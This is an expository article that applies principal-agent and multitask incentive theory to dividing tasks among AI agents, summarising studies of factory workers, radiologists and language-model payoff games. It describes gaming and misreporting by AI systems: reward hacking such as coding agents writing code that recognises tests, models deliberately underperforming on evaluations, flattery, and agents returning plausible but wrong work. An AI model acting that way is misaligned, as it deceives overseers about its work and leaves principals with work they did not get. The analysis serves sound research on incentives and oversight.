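# Allocating difficult tasks among AI agents of differing reliability

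## Tasks, agents and incentives: the basic terms

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, such as reading files, running programs, searching the web and revising drafts. Businesses have begun to delegate whole tasks to agents. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, mention law firms that use Harvey for due diligence and software teams that assign bug fixes to Devin, a coding agent. A business with several agents and a variety of tasks has to decide which agent gets which task. Agents differ in how often they succeed and in what they do when success is unlikely. One may stop and report the problem, while another may return work that looks complete but is wrong.

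Economists have studied the human version of this problem since the 1970s, in principal-agent theory and contract theory. Ross (1973) defined an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts for or on behalf of another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. The usual example is an employee and an employer. When the workers are AI systems, the principal is the person, firm or AI system that assigns tasks and bears the consequences, and the agent is the AI system that carries out a task. A coordinating agent that splits a job among sub-agents is both their principal and the agent of whoever gave it the job. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect delegation between AI systems to become far more common.

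### What the principal cannot see

Suppose a software firm subscribes to two coding agents from different vendors and divides its backlog between them. The firm reads the code the agents return but sees little of how they produced it.

To save money, one vendor cuts the computation its agent may use on each job, and the agent no longer reruns the tests after a change. The firm still receives a patch, which may even work. This is moral hazard, in which the principal cannot observe the agent's effort, so the agent or its operator can supply less than the principal wants. The other vendor knows from its own trials that its agent often fails on bugs involving several processes running at once, but the firm does not know this when it assigns such a bug. This is adverse selection, in which the agent, or the company behind it, knows the agent's ability or costs and the principal does not. Rauba,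 Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, separate the two by timing, since adverse selection arises from what the agent already is before the principal delegates and moral hazard from what it does afterwards.

Hidden information does harm only when the parties' interests also conflict. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom that year's economics prize, traces the problem to a conflict of interests combined with actions that nobody can observe perfectly. In car insurance, for example, insurers could safely pay every claim in full if drivers were equally careful with or without cover. Even if drivers were less careful when insured, insurers who could see every careless act could pay for true accidents and refuse other claims. Holmstrom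 and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, formalize the case where interests don't conflict. If B, the principal's benefit from the agent's efforts, equals −C, where C is the agent's private cost, the two parties have the same objective, and the best outcome requires no incentive pay, however little the principal sees.

Where interests do conflict, the standard remedy is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine. The owner cannot watch the miner but can see whether a dig yields $2,000 of gold or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. Under a flat wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard, so the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a large find, the miner works hard, and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus. The bonus works because the owner can measure the result. Much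 of the difficulty with AI agents comes from tasks whose results cannot be measured this way.

An AI agent is hard to monitor, even though it leaves more records than a miner does. Rauba and colleagues point out that each agent works from its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), that nobody can yet work out an agent's reasons from its parameters, and that the reasoning an agent writes down may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Someone would have to read even a complete record, and if that takes longer than the task itself, the firm would have done better to write the patch in-house.

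### Difficulty and measurability

Difficulty is how far a task lowers the chance of success for a given agent and a given effort. Measurability is how accurately the principal can tell whether the agent did the task well. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing complexity and verifiability as separate task characteristics. An ordinary software firm has both easy and difficult tasks, and each group includes some work that is easy to measure and some that is hard to measure. People often confuse difficulty with low measurability because the results of difficult work tend to be hard to judge.

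Renaming a function throughout a program is easy to do and easy to measure, because in many languages a missed instance stops the program from compiling. Most agents may be unable to prove that an encryption routine never leaks its key, yet a proof-checking program can confirm a correct proof. A short note for future maintainers on why a piece of code exists is easy to write, but the firm learns whether the note is any good only when somebody needs it, perhaps two years later. Choosing the structure of a system that has to last a decade is hard to do and hard to measure. So is open-ended research, which Tomašev and colleagues give as their example of a task with low verifiability.

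A firm that confuses difficulty with measurability will spend its checking effort on the wrong tasks. It will have senior engineers examine the proof, which a program could have checked, and accept the maintenance notes without scrutiny because they looked simple. Difficulty affects which agent has a good chance of success, but a reward for success is meaningful only if the task is measurable enough for the principal to find out whether the agent succeeded.

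One job can have both kinds of quality. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a building contractor, the homeowner can easily tell whether the work finished on time but has no measure of courtesy or attention to detail, though neither is especially difficult for the contractor. Their multitask model starts from jobs like this and explains why rewards shift effort toward measured work.

### Ability and effort

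Reliability is the probability that an agent does a given kind of task as intended. It depends on the agent's ability and on its effort, where effort means whatever the agent can put into a task at some cost to itself or its operator: computation, checking, time. For language models Sreenivas and Larson give this a simple form. Let x be the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that the agent spends on a task. The quality of the output, which they measure as accuracy in percent, is then

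q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

In this formula, x stands for effort and M for ability. M is the ceiling the model approaches as it works longer, and k sets how quickly it approaches that ceiling.

A success rate alone does not separate them. Take two agents with k = 0.5 per thousand tokens. The first has a ceiling of 90% and spends 2,000 tokens on each task; the second has a ceiling of 57% and spends 12,000. Both succeed about 57% of the time. If each doubles its tokens, the first rises to about 78% and the second stays where it was. (The figures are invented; the formula is Sreenivas and Larson's.)

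The two agents need different remedies. A larger reward would make the second agent's answers longer but no more successful, so the principal should give the task to another agent. The first agent is capable, so the principal should keep it on the task and change its reward. Suppose its operator receives a share α of the value of the output and pays c for each token, with c expressed relative to that value. The operator's best budget is x* = (1/k) ln(αMk/c), which is zero whenever α is at or below τ = c/(Mk). At that budget quality equals M(1 − τ/α), so a larger share moves quality towards the ceiling M but never past it. With τ = 0.1, a share of 0.2 yields half the ceiling, a share of 0.5 yields 80% of it, and the whole value of the output yields only 90%.

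Reasoning models on complex problems often have what Sreenivas and Larson call a burn-in period, a stretch of tokens during which accuracy stays at zero. Cutting tokens can therefore prevent any success on hard tasks even when it barely affects routine ones. Ability, M, is fixed for a model, but a vendor can run more than one model. In Sreenivas and Larson's analysis, a vendor with a cheap model and a strong one may switch to the strong one once the vendor's share of the value passes a threshold. The firm does not see which model the vendor runs or how many tokens it uses. A better reward can thus raise the ability applied to a task as well as the effort.

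Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairings of open-weight models on mathematics problems and exam questions from many subjects. Simulated principals and agents, learning by trial and error, settled on contracts close to those the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the arithmetic holds for realistic curves, but weaker evidence about actual vendors, because no vendor took part and the simulated principal could observe the quality of every output.

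### What an incentive is for an AI agent

An employee's incentives are usually pay or the prospect of promotion or dismissal, but for an AI agent the word "incentive" can mean any of three arrangements. These take effect at different times and affect different parties.

The first incentive is the reward in training. A procedure scores the agent's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. By the time the firm assigns a bug, training is over and only the habits it produced remain. If the score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted, the habits will be poor too. Tomašev and colleagues treat this mismatch as the form the principal-agent problem takes in most present systems, which arguably have no hidden agenda. They add, however, that models in controlled studies have deliberately underperformed on evaluations. The familiar failure is reward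 hacking, in which the system obtains a high score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. For instance, a coding agent rewarded in training for passing tests might write code that recognises the tests.

An incentive can also be a payoff that the principal writes into the instructions, such as ten points for a correct answer and one point off for every database query. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of payoff to examine whether a language agent will make queries that lower its own payoff when the information mainly helps the agent that works after it. Experiments are needed to find out whether numbers in a prompt change what a model does.

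Money is another incentive, and it goes to the company that operates the agent. The theory applies directly here because the operator is a business with costs and revenues. Sreenivas and Larson note that operators commonly charge by the token, so they earn more from long-winded output and needless reasoning on simple problems, and that they can also save money by running a cheaper model without telling customers. The operator may also train the model, so the way customers pay can influence the training reward. These incentives can conflict. The software firm's agent, for example, may have learned to pass tests and been instructed to be brief, while its vendor may earn more from longer output.

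Incentive theory can apply to a model that, as far as anyone knows, does not mind working. Holmstrom (1979) treated effort as a productive input that the agent dislikes supplying, and derived the conflict of objectives from that dislike. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) dropped the assumption that all work is unpleasant. Their worker may enjoy the job up to some limit and will do a fair amount of it for a fixed wage. Objectives still conflict because attention is limited, and the more of it the worker gives to one task, the harder it becomes to attend to the others. A model with a fixed token budget has the same limit, since tokens used on one file are not available for the next.

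So the theory requires behaviour that shifts with reward, a limit that forces trade-offs, and a principal who sees only part of the result, but it does not require the agent to have an inner life. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), on AI agents that recommend purchases, goes further and assumes neither intentions nor a utility function. It treats the agent as a function from context and prices to a recommendation, and defines misalignment as a measurable pattern in which the agent, on average, recommends more expensive products when its information suggests that the user is rich, even though the user never asked for this. One can study incentives in the same way, by changing the reward and recording how the output changes.

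How much of the theory applies to AI agents is disputed. Rauba and colleagues argue that maximising behaviour is often a more natural assumption for AI agents than for people, since developers explicitly train these systems to optimise an objective. But a model trained to optimise a score need not pursue that score, or anything else, consistently afterwards. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that a principal who wants to realign an agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as a human would. They also report that the behaviour of language models can change when someone rewords a prompt without altering its meaning. An incentive might therefore work on a model in one phrasing and fail in another, which an employer would not expect of a bonus. The theory can be relied on for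 operators, but its predictions about the models themselves need to be tested.

### A running example

One small case will serve to compare ways of dividing the work. A principal has 10 routine tasks and 10 hard ones. Each is worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. There are two agents, A and B, and each can take 10 tasks. Their reliabilities are:

| | Routine task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
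| Agent A | 98% | 80% |
| Agent B | 95% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how difficulty depends on the agent. A drops 18 percentage points from a routine task to a hard one, while B drops 45.

We assume at first that the principal knows all four percentages, can tell hard tasks from routine ones beforehand, and can see afterwards whether each task succeeded. We also assume that the agents' effort is constant. Under these conditions there is no moral hazard or adverse selection, and the principal only has to decide which agent gets which task. Treating all tasks as equally valuable is also a simplification. Tomašev and colleagues list criticality and reversibility among the characteristics of a task, and an agent that deletes a database leaves the principal worse off than one that does nothing.

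The agents together have room for exactly 20 tasks, so to use them fully, the principal only has to choose h, the number of hard tasks A takes. A then also takes 10 − h routine tasks, which leaves B with 10 − h hard tasks and h routine ones.

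## How rewards pull effort toward measured work

In the running example each agent's effort stays constant. Real agents, or the companies that operate them, can put more computation and checking into one task than another, so a reward for one task affects how much the others get. Holmstrom and Milgrom introduce this problem through a dispute about whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A theory in which the worker has only one task cannot represent the opponents' worry, because it includes no other task for the worker to neglect.

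### The model step by step

An agent chooses how much effort to put into each of n tasks, or into each of n qualities of a single task. Write t₁, …, tₙ for these efforts. They cost the agent C(t) and bring the principal an expected benefit B(t). The principal cannot see the efforts. In the simplest version it sees one signal for each task,

xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σᵢ². A test suite that catches nearly every fault gives a signal with a small variance, while a task that nobody can measure has an infinite one. The matrix Σ collects these variances, along with any covariances between the errors.

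The agent's pay is linear in the signals. It equals α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β, where αᵢ is the rate paid per unit of measured performance on task i and β is a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in an earlier paper that, under the same assumptions about risk, linear pay is the best contract for an agent that adjusts its effort continuously while watching its results accumulate.

The agent dislikes risk, to a degree r. With normal errors and the exponential utility function that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, an uncertain payment is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance. To the agent, then, the contract is worth as much as a certain payment of

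α·t + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

where α·t is the expected bonus and αᵀΣα is the variance of the pay. The principal is indifferent to risk and expects B(t) − α·t − β. When we add the two together, the pay cancels out and leaves

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

The principal chooses the rates that maximize this total, taking into account that the agent will choose the efforts that suit it best at those rates. The principal uses β to divide the total.

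The agent adds effort to task i until a little more would cost as much as it earns. This gives αᵢ = Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the marginal cost of effort on that task. Marginal costs can depend on everything else the agent is doing, so let Cᵢⱼ be the amount by which extra effort on task j raises the marginal cost of task i. A positive Cᵢⱼ means that the two tasks compete for the agent's attention, and a negative one means that work on either makes the other easier. If [Cᵢⱼ] is the matrix of these numbers, a small change dα in the rates changes the efforts by [Cᵢⱼ]⁻¹dα. At the best rates a small change no longer alters the total, which requires B′ − α = r[Cᵢⱼ]Σα, or

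α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′.

Here B′ lists the marginal benefits B₁, …, Bₙ that the principal gets from effort on each task, and I is the identity matrix.

If the tasks do not interact and the errors are unrelated, the formula reduces to αᵢ = Bᵢ/(1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²), and the principal can set each rate without considering the other tasks. The rate is lower when the signal is noisier, the agent is more risk-averse, or effort responds less to pay (a larger Cᵢᵢ).

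### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Now suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only the first. A reward for the second is impossible, so α₂ = 0, and the agent works on it only to the point where further effort would start to be a burden. Teachers teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it, and this unpaid effort is exactly what a badly chosen bonus can destroy. Each extra unit of effort on task 1 changes effort on task 2 by −C₁₂/C₂₂. A reward for task 1 therefore brings the principal B₁ from the measured task minus B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the other, and the best rate is

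α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Suppose both tasks are equally valuable (B₁ = B₂ = 1), C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, and rσ₁² = 1. The table gives the best rate for three values of C₁₂. Effort and the two parties' total value are measured relative to their levels with no bonus.

| How the tasks interact | Best rate α₁ | Change in measured effort | Change in unmeasured effort | Gain in total value |
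|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (C₁₂ = 0) | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Competing (C₁₂ = 0.5) | 0.286 | +0.38 | −0.19 | 0.095 |
| Mutually helpful (C₁₂ = −0.5) | 0.857 | +1.14 | +0.57 | 0.857 |

When the tasks compete, the best bonus is a little over half of what it would be for independent tasks, and it still takes effort away from the unmeasured task. A principal who ignored the unmeasured task by leaving B₂ out of the calculation would set the rate at 0.571, twice the best value. Measured effort would then rise by 0.76 and unmeasured effort would fall by 0.38. Results on the measured task would be much better, but the total gain over a fixed wage would be exactly zero.

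The best rate can stay well below the value of the measured task even when the agent doesn't mind risk. A large AI company may not care whether its income from one customer varies, which makes r close to zero. With r = 0 and C₁₂ = 0.5, the best rate is 0.5, half the value of the measured task. A perfect measure of task 1 gives the same rate, because in both cases the reduction comes entirely from the neglect of task 2.

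In the running example, suppose each agent takes five routine and five hard tasks. Tests check the routine tasks, but nobody can judge the hard ones in time to base pay on the results. At its normal effort, A completes 4.9 routine and 4 hard tasks on average. Suppose a bonus for passing the tests leads A's operator to move computation to the routine tasks, which raises A's reliability on them from 98% to 99% and lowers it on hard tasks from 80% to 70%. (These shifts are invented.) A now completes an average of 4.95 routine and 3.5 hard tasks. The principal sees a small improvement in the tested work but gets 0.45 fewer completed tasks overall.

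### When the best reward is none

If attention to one task is a perfect substitute for attention to the other, the agent's cost depends only on the sum t₁ + t₂. The agent then puts all its paid effort into the task with the higher rate of pay, and divides its attention only if the rates are equal. Since the unmeasured task pays nothing, the agent will work on both only if the measured task pays nothing too.

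Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a building contractor, with punctuality as the measured task and care as the unmeasured one. They assume that a job done without care is worthless. On a fixed wage, the contractor works until more work would be unpleasant and does not mind how that time is divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture. Any bonus for punctuality moves all the contractor's attention to the deadline and makes the job worthless. A penalty for punctuality only makes the contractor work less. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and the homeowner can measure the finishing date perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do.

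The two-task formula can give a negative rate. With B₂ = 3 and C₁₂ = 0.5, α₁ is −0.286, so the principal would fine the agent for measured output to push it toward the more valuable unmeasured work. But if the agent can lower its measured output without effort, it would do that instead, and the best available rate is again zero. A small bonus may also not be worth offering. Where even the first unit of effort is unpleasant, the principal must offer at least that unit's marginal cost, C′(0), to get any effort, which imposes a risk cost of at least ½r[C′(0)]²σ² on the agent.

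A principal who cannot reward a task can still make the agent's other options less attractive. An office may forbid personal telephone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit. In the model, such restrictions should be strictest for workers whose performance is hard to measure. Unlike a salesperson on commission, a bureaucrat on a fixed wage does not earn more by returning to work. Similarly, a software firm that has no measure of how well an agent's code is designed can remove the agent's access to its test files.

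The fast-food industry fits the theory well. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit bonus, though the stores were otherwise very similar. They argue that the franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant, and so won't neglect it in response to a steep reward for sales. A hired manager with the same reward might let the restaurant run down. The pattern is only a correlation, and other theories of the firm also predict differences between owners and employees.

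### A precise measure of the wrong thing

The problems so far come from work that nobody measures. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) examines contracts based on a measure that differs from the principal's objective. These contracts generally fail to give ideal incentives, even when the agent does not mind risk. How well they perform depends on how the measure relates to the objective, and making the measure more precise does not help by itself.

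In a small example (with invented numbers), an agent meets two kinds of bug equally often and can tell them apart, while the principal cannot. Each unit of effort is worth 2 to the principal on a serious bug and nothing on a trivial one. Effort e costs the agent ½e². Ideally, the agent would put 2 units into each serious bug and none into the trivial ones, for an average surplus of 1. Suppose the principal pays for each log line that records a fix. If effort produces log lines at the same rate on both kinds of bug, the agent works equally on both, and the best pay rate yields a surplus of only ½. If only serious bugs produce log lines, the contract can reach the full surplus of 1. If only trivial bugs do, every positive rate is harmful. All three logs are accurate, but they differ in whether effort adds log lines on the same bugs where it adds value.

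For a principal with AI agents, this means a better test suite is sometimes not worth building, because it may remove noise from a score that rises mostly for the wrong kind of work.

### Evidence from factories and a radiology practice

Field studies of human workers have given the theory mixed support, partly because managers in many workplaces can observe quality that the contract doesn't reward. In a study by Lazear, car windscreen installers earned a piece rate but had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own cost. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for jobs in which managers could not trace a defect to the worker responsible.

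Hong and colleagues ran an experiment in five factories in Fujian, China, where 126 workers packed clocks and satellite-navigation devices, assembled alarm units or fitted small parts into clock modules. Managers recorded how much each worker produced but inspected at most 5% of the units, without noting who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit and counted each worker's mistakes. After a baseline round, each worker completed a bonus round and a control round, in random order. The bonus paid a piece rate for output above an hourly target, which was set on average 24% above normal productivity. In a typical session, it added about 40% to a worker's base pay. In the control round, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

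Hourly output rose by 25.6% over the baseline with the bonus and by 9.4% with the letter alone, so the money added about 16 percentage points. The average defect rate was 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% in the control round and 1.6% in the bonus round. The increase of a third from the control round to the bonus round narrowly misses the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Hong and colleagues also report a 72% rise in defects from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so they had to add a tiny constant before taking logarithms. They found that the result held for different constants, but the plain averages give a better sense of the size of the increase.

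Workers who normally earned an hourly wage accounted for most of the effect. The bonus raised their output by 29% over the control round, against 3.7% for workers who normally earned piece rates, and only the hourly workers made significantly more mistakes. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) keep this as the main qualification to their findings in the version published in the *International Economic Review*. They argue that people on piece rates already work close to their limit on quantity, where additional effort is harder, so another bonus raises their output little. However, the experimenters did not assign the normal pay schemes, and factories that pay by the hour may differ from the others in ways that the study could not rule out.

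The bonus may still have been worthwhile for the factories, because output net of defects rose. Whether it was depends on how much harm a faulty alarm does once a customer relies on it. The study also suggests that observing quality can protect it even when nobody pays for it. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List used tasks where managers could observe quality, and found that workers did not sacrifice it for quantity. Hong and colleagues therefore advise principals who cannot reward quality to observe it anyway, and perhaps to publish the results. For an AI agent, this advice works only if someone acts on the observations, for example by retraining the model or moving work to another vendor.

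Workers who can choose among tasks can shift their effort even without a bonus. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists, who could read cases out of queue order. The doctors tended to group similar cases and to bring forward those they expected to finish quickly, and did so more as they gained experience. Because chance decided which cases entered a doctor's queue, the study could use that variation to estimate the causal effect of these departures on productivity. The departures lowered productivity, and putting the shortest cases first was especially harmful. Grouping similar cases slowed doctors down when they arranged the groups themselves, but sped them up when the groups arose without their choice. According to the trade publication Health Imaging, the departures lengthened reading times by 13%, and avoiding them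 would have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profit by 3%.

Ibanez and colleagues attribute the loss to the time spent choosing, so their study is evidence about discretion more than about pay. A program can sort a queue in a fraction of a second, so AI agents may lose hardly any time this way. The preference for quick cases matters more, because if agents may pick their own work and the principal counts finished tasks, the count will rise first on the easy ones.

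### The model applied to trained AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training. The developer is the principal, and the agent's reward is the score it receives from an evaluation, such as a reward model (a program trained to rate outputs). Wang and Huang conclude that any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. On this view, reward hacking is the normal outcome of optimisation, and fixing one instance does not remove the cause.

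They derive this from assumptions they call axioms. Output quality has N ≥ 2 dimensions, and the evaluation reports only K < N of them. The agent has limited total effort, and how it divides that effort depends on the evaluation. For agents with tools, a further axiom is that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, since the agent can misuse it. A fixed fraction of the pairs of tools also add at least one dimension each, since the agent can combine them badly.

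The principal values dimension i at weight wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards a measured dimension at weight rᵢ (unrelated to the r that stood for risk aversion). The agent behaves as if it maximised quality with these effective weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one

The number λ measures the gap between the agent's aims and the principal's, from 0, where the agent pursues exactly what the principal wants, to 1, where it pursues only the score. The distortion index Dᵢ is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight wᵢ. Every unmeasured dimension has Dᵢ = 1 − λ, the lowest value any dimension can have, so the agent gives it less than its proper share of a fixed budget.

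Suppose a coding agent's work is valued equally for passing tests, which the evaluation measures, and for being easy to maintain, which the evaluation ignores. All weights are 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The effective weights are then 1 for passing tests and 0.5 for maintainability, so the agent spends 80% of its effort on passing tests and 20% on maintainability. The principal would want an even split, and the total value is 5% below the best possible. With λ = 0.1, the split is 55 to 45 and the loss is about 0.1%.

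Wang and Huang see the index as the main advantage of applying the theory to AI. An employer can rarely work out how a bonus scheme weights each quality of an employee's work, but a developer can often compute how a reward model's score changes with each quality of an output. The developer could then rank the qualities by risk before releasing the system. For instance, if human raters prefer pleasing answers to correct but unwelcome ones, the index for user satisfaction will be high, and the theory predicts flattery. If scores rise with length, it predicts wordy answers. Both behaviours were known before the theory, so these examples illustrate the index but do not test it.

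The proof that unmeasured qualities get too little effort is sound if one accepts the effective weights, but those weights already contain the gap. When λ is zero, the distortion disappears, even though the evaluation is as incomplete as before. Wang and Huang argue that anyone who denies that agents respond to evaluation must deny that alignment training works at all. But an agent could respond to training by coming to value what the principal values, which would satisfy their axiom and leave no gap. Training is unlikely to achieve this perfectly, and reward hacking has persisted through several generations of models. Still, in the coding example the problem is serious at λ = 0.5 and negligible at λ = 0.1, and the axioms do not determine which value a given system has.

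The effective weights also assume that the evaluation measures some dimensions and omits the rest. The axiom about evaluation is broader, since it allows any summary with fewer than N numbers. One such summary is a single score equal to the principal's total value, Σwᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the quality achieved on dimension i. Rewarding that score would produce no distortion. Wang and Huang dismiss single overall scores for compressing every dimension into one number. A better test, from Baker's analysis, is whether the score rises when the principal's value rises. No developer has a score that does this perfectly for open-ended work, but a developer can make a score track the principal's value more closely without adding dimensions to it.

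Wang and Huang claim that a dimension with a higher distortion index gets more effort, provided that effort is equally productive on all dimensions. This is correct if the true weights are also equal, a condition the paper does not state. The agent responds to the effective weight, which is the index Dᵢ multiplied by the true weight wᵢ. Suppose a measured quality has a true weight of 1 and an index of 1, while an unmeasured quality has a true weight of 10 and an index of 0.5. The effective weights are 1 and 5, so the unmeasured quality gets more effort despite its lower index. When the true weights differ, the index can still rank dimensions by how far effort departs proportionally from its ideal level, at least when quality follows the same power of effort on every dimension. That ranking is arguably more useful to a developer deciding what to monitor.

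Whether a measured dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. A related claim, that it gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, conflicts with the paper's main result. In the coding example, if the reward weight for passing tests is lowered to 0.5, the index for passing tests is 0.75. The agent still spends 69% of its effort on passing tests, more than the ideal half, because maintainability has an index of only 0.5.

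Wang and Huang claim that distortion grows without limit as agents receive more tools. They show that the share of quality that evaluation covers must shrink if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. When every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and twenty create at least 210, so an evaluation that covers one dimension per tool drops from about 18% coverage to under 10%. They then cite their main result to infer that lower coverage means greater distortion. But that result shows only that some loss exists whenever coverage is incomplete, not how the loss changes with coverage.

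The inference can fail. With all weights still at 1, λ at 0.5, and quality growing as the square root of effort, the loss peaks at 5.7% of the best possible value when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, and falls to 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. With so few measured dimensions, the agent has few places to shift effort, so it spreads most of it over the unmeasured ones in the right proportions. If the evaluation instead applies the same total pressure however few dimensions it covers, each measured dimension carries a larger reward as coverage shrinks, and the loss rises from 18% at one third coverage to 80% at one hundredth. That assumption seems reasonable for a model trained hard on a narrow score, and it would make the claim hold, but the paper neither states nor defends it. The total loss also depends on how much the principal cares about each interaction between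 tools, since hundreds of new dimensions with tiny weights would do little harm.

Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proof, that above some level of capability, an agent may gain more from producing work that is hard to evaluate than from producing better work. More capability could then leave the principal worse off.

Wang and Huang report no experiment. They suggest that later work give the same base model progressively larger sets of tools and measure qualities that its evaluation ignores. They also propose estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation, which would be hard if the agent can't be kept from knowing who is checking its work.

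## How AI agents respond to payoffs and to difficulty

The multitask model assumes that an agent weighs the effort a task takes against the payoff. Experiments are needed to test whether language models do this. They are also needed to test how models respond to harder tasks, because an agent that is unlikely to succeed honestly may find another way to pass.

### A costly favour to another agent

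Dane Malenfant built the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game for *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. The game follows Holmstrom's theory of teams, in which members put in too little effort because each bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only a share of what the team produces.

In the basic game, two agents each choose an option from their own list, where the value of every option is visible. One option on each list is unsafe, but an agent cannot tell which one on its own list. Before choosing, each agent can either answer an easy question, which earns it 0.35, or give up k to query which option on the other agent's list is unsafe. An agent that makes this query can then post a warning. Each agent earns 0.15 for choosing the best safe option on its own list, and if both do so, the team earns a further reward of 1 in total.

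To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script. A query then always led to team success, and answering the easy question always prevented it. If the agent receives a share α of the team reward, querying changes its own payoff by α − 0.35 − k. It therefore breaks even at

α*(k) = 0.35 + k.

With a query cost of 0.10, the agent gains from querying only if its share of the team reward exceeds 0.45. An agent with a share of 0.40 would lose 0.05 by querying, although the pair would gain 0.70. The pair's gain is the team reward of 1 plus the partner's 0.15 for a correct choice, minus the query cost and the 0.35 the agent gives up by querying.

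Five models each made 3,015 such decisions. For each of nine query costs, Malenfant estimated the share at which a model began to query more than half the time. The estimates differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never queried when doing so would have lowered its payoff by 0.05, and always queried when doing so would have raised its payoff by 0.05.

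Anthropic's Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 queried more than half the time throughout, so they had no boundary to estimate. Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where it lost by querying. Opus did the same in 46.3%, despite its small average error. Fable and Opus both answered every separate question about the payoffs correctly, so neither had misunderstood them. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to sparing the other agent an unsafe choice.

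Opus queried in only 14.8% of cases where a query would have lowered its payoff by 0.05, but in 46.3% of all cases where a query would have lowered its payoff. It must therefore have queried more often in the remaining cases, most of which presumably involved a larger loss. This is odd, because an agent that traded its own payoff against its partner's safety would query less as the loss grew.

The models behaved differently again when they played the full game with no scripted partner. If both agents query and use the warnings, each gets 0.65 − k, where k is the deduction for querying. If both answer the easy question, each gets 0.35, so both do better by querying when k is below 0.30. Mutual querying is stable only up to k = 0.15, because above that an agent does better by leaving the query to its partner.

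| Query cost k | Sol | Opus | Muse | Nemotron | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 87% | 52% | 36% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 46% | 8% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 13% | 3% | 24% | 0% |

*How often each model queried in the full game*

Fable hardly responded to the cost in the scripted test but almost stopped querying at a cost of 0.15 with a real partner. This may be because the script guaranteed that a query would help, whereas a real partner might waste it. At a cost of 0.10 and equal shares, an agent gains from querying only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will query too. Muse queried less as the cost rose because it increasingly failed to give any valid answer. It hardly ever earned the local reward instead. Someone looking only at the query rate could mistake this for saving effort.

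Opus also queried less often in larger groups. The team reward requires every member to choose correctly, so each agent has to rely on more partners as the group grows. Opus's query rate fell from 90% in groups of two to 15% in groups of ten, while Sol still queried 96% of the time in groups of ten.

### Stated payoffs and trained-in payoffs

Some models can follow a payoff stated in a prompt to within a few hundredths, so they can do the theory's arithmetic. But the points have no use outside the conversation, and a model that gives up 0.10 points for a query loses nothing else. The experiment therefore tests how closely a model follows a written objective, and whether other dispositions override it. In the scripted test, Fable's other dispositions usually overrode the objective. For a principal, a payoff in the prompt is a kind of instruction, and its effect has to be measured for each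 model in the setting where the model will work.

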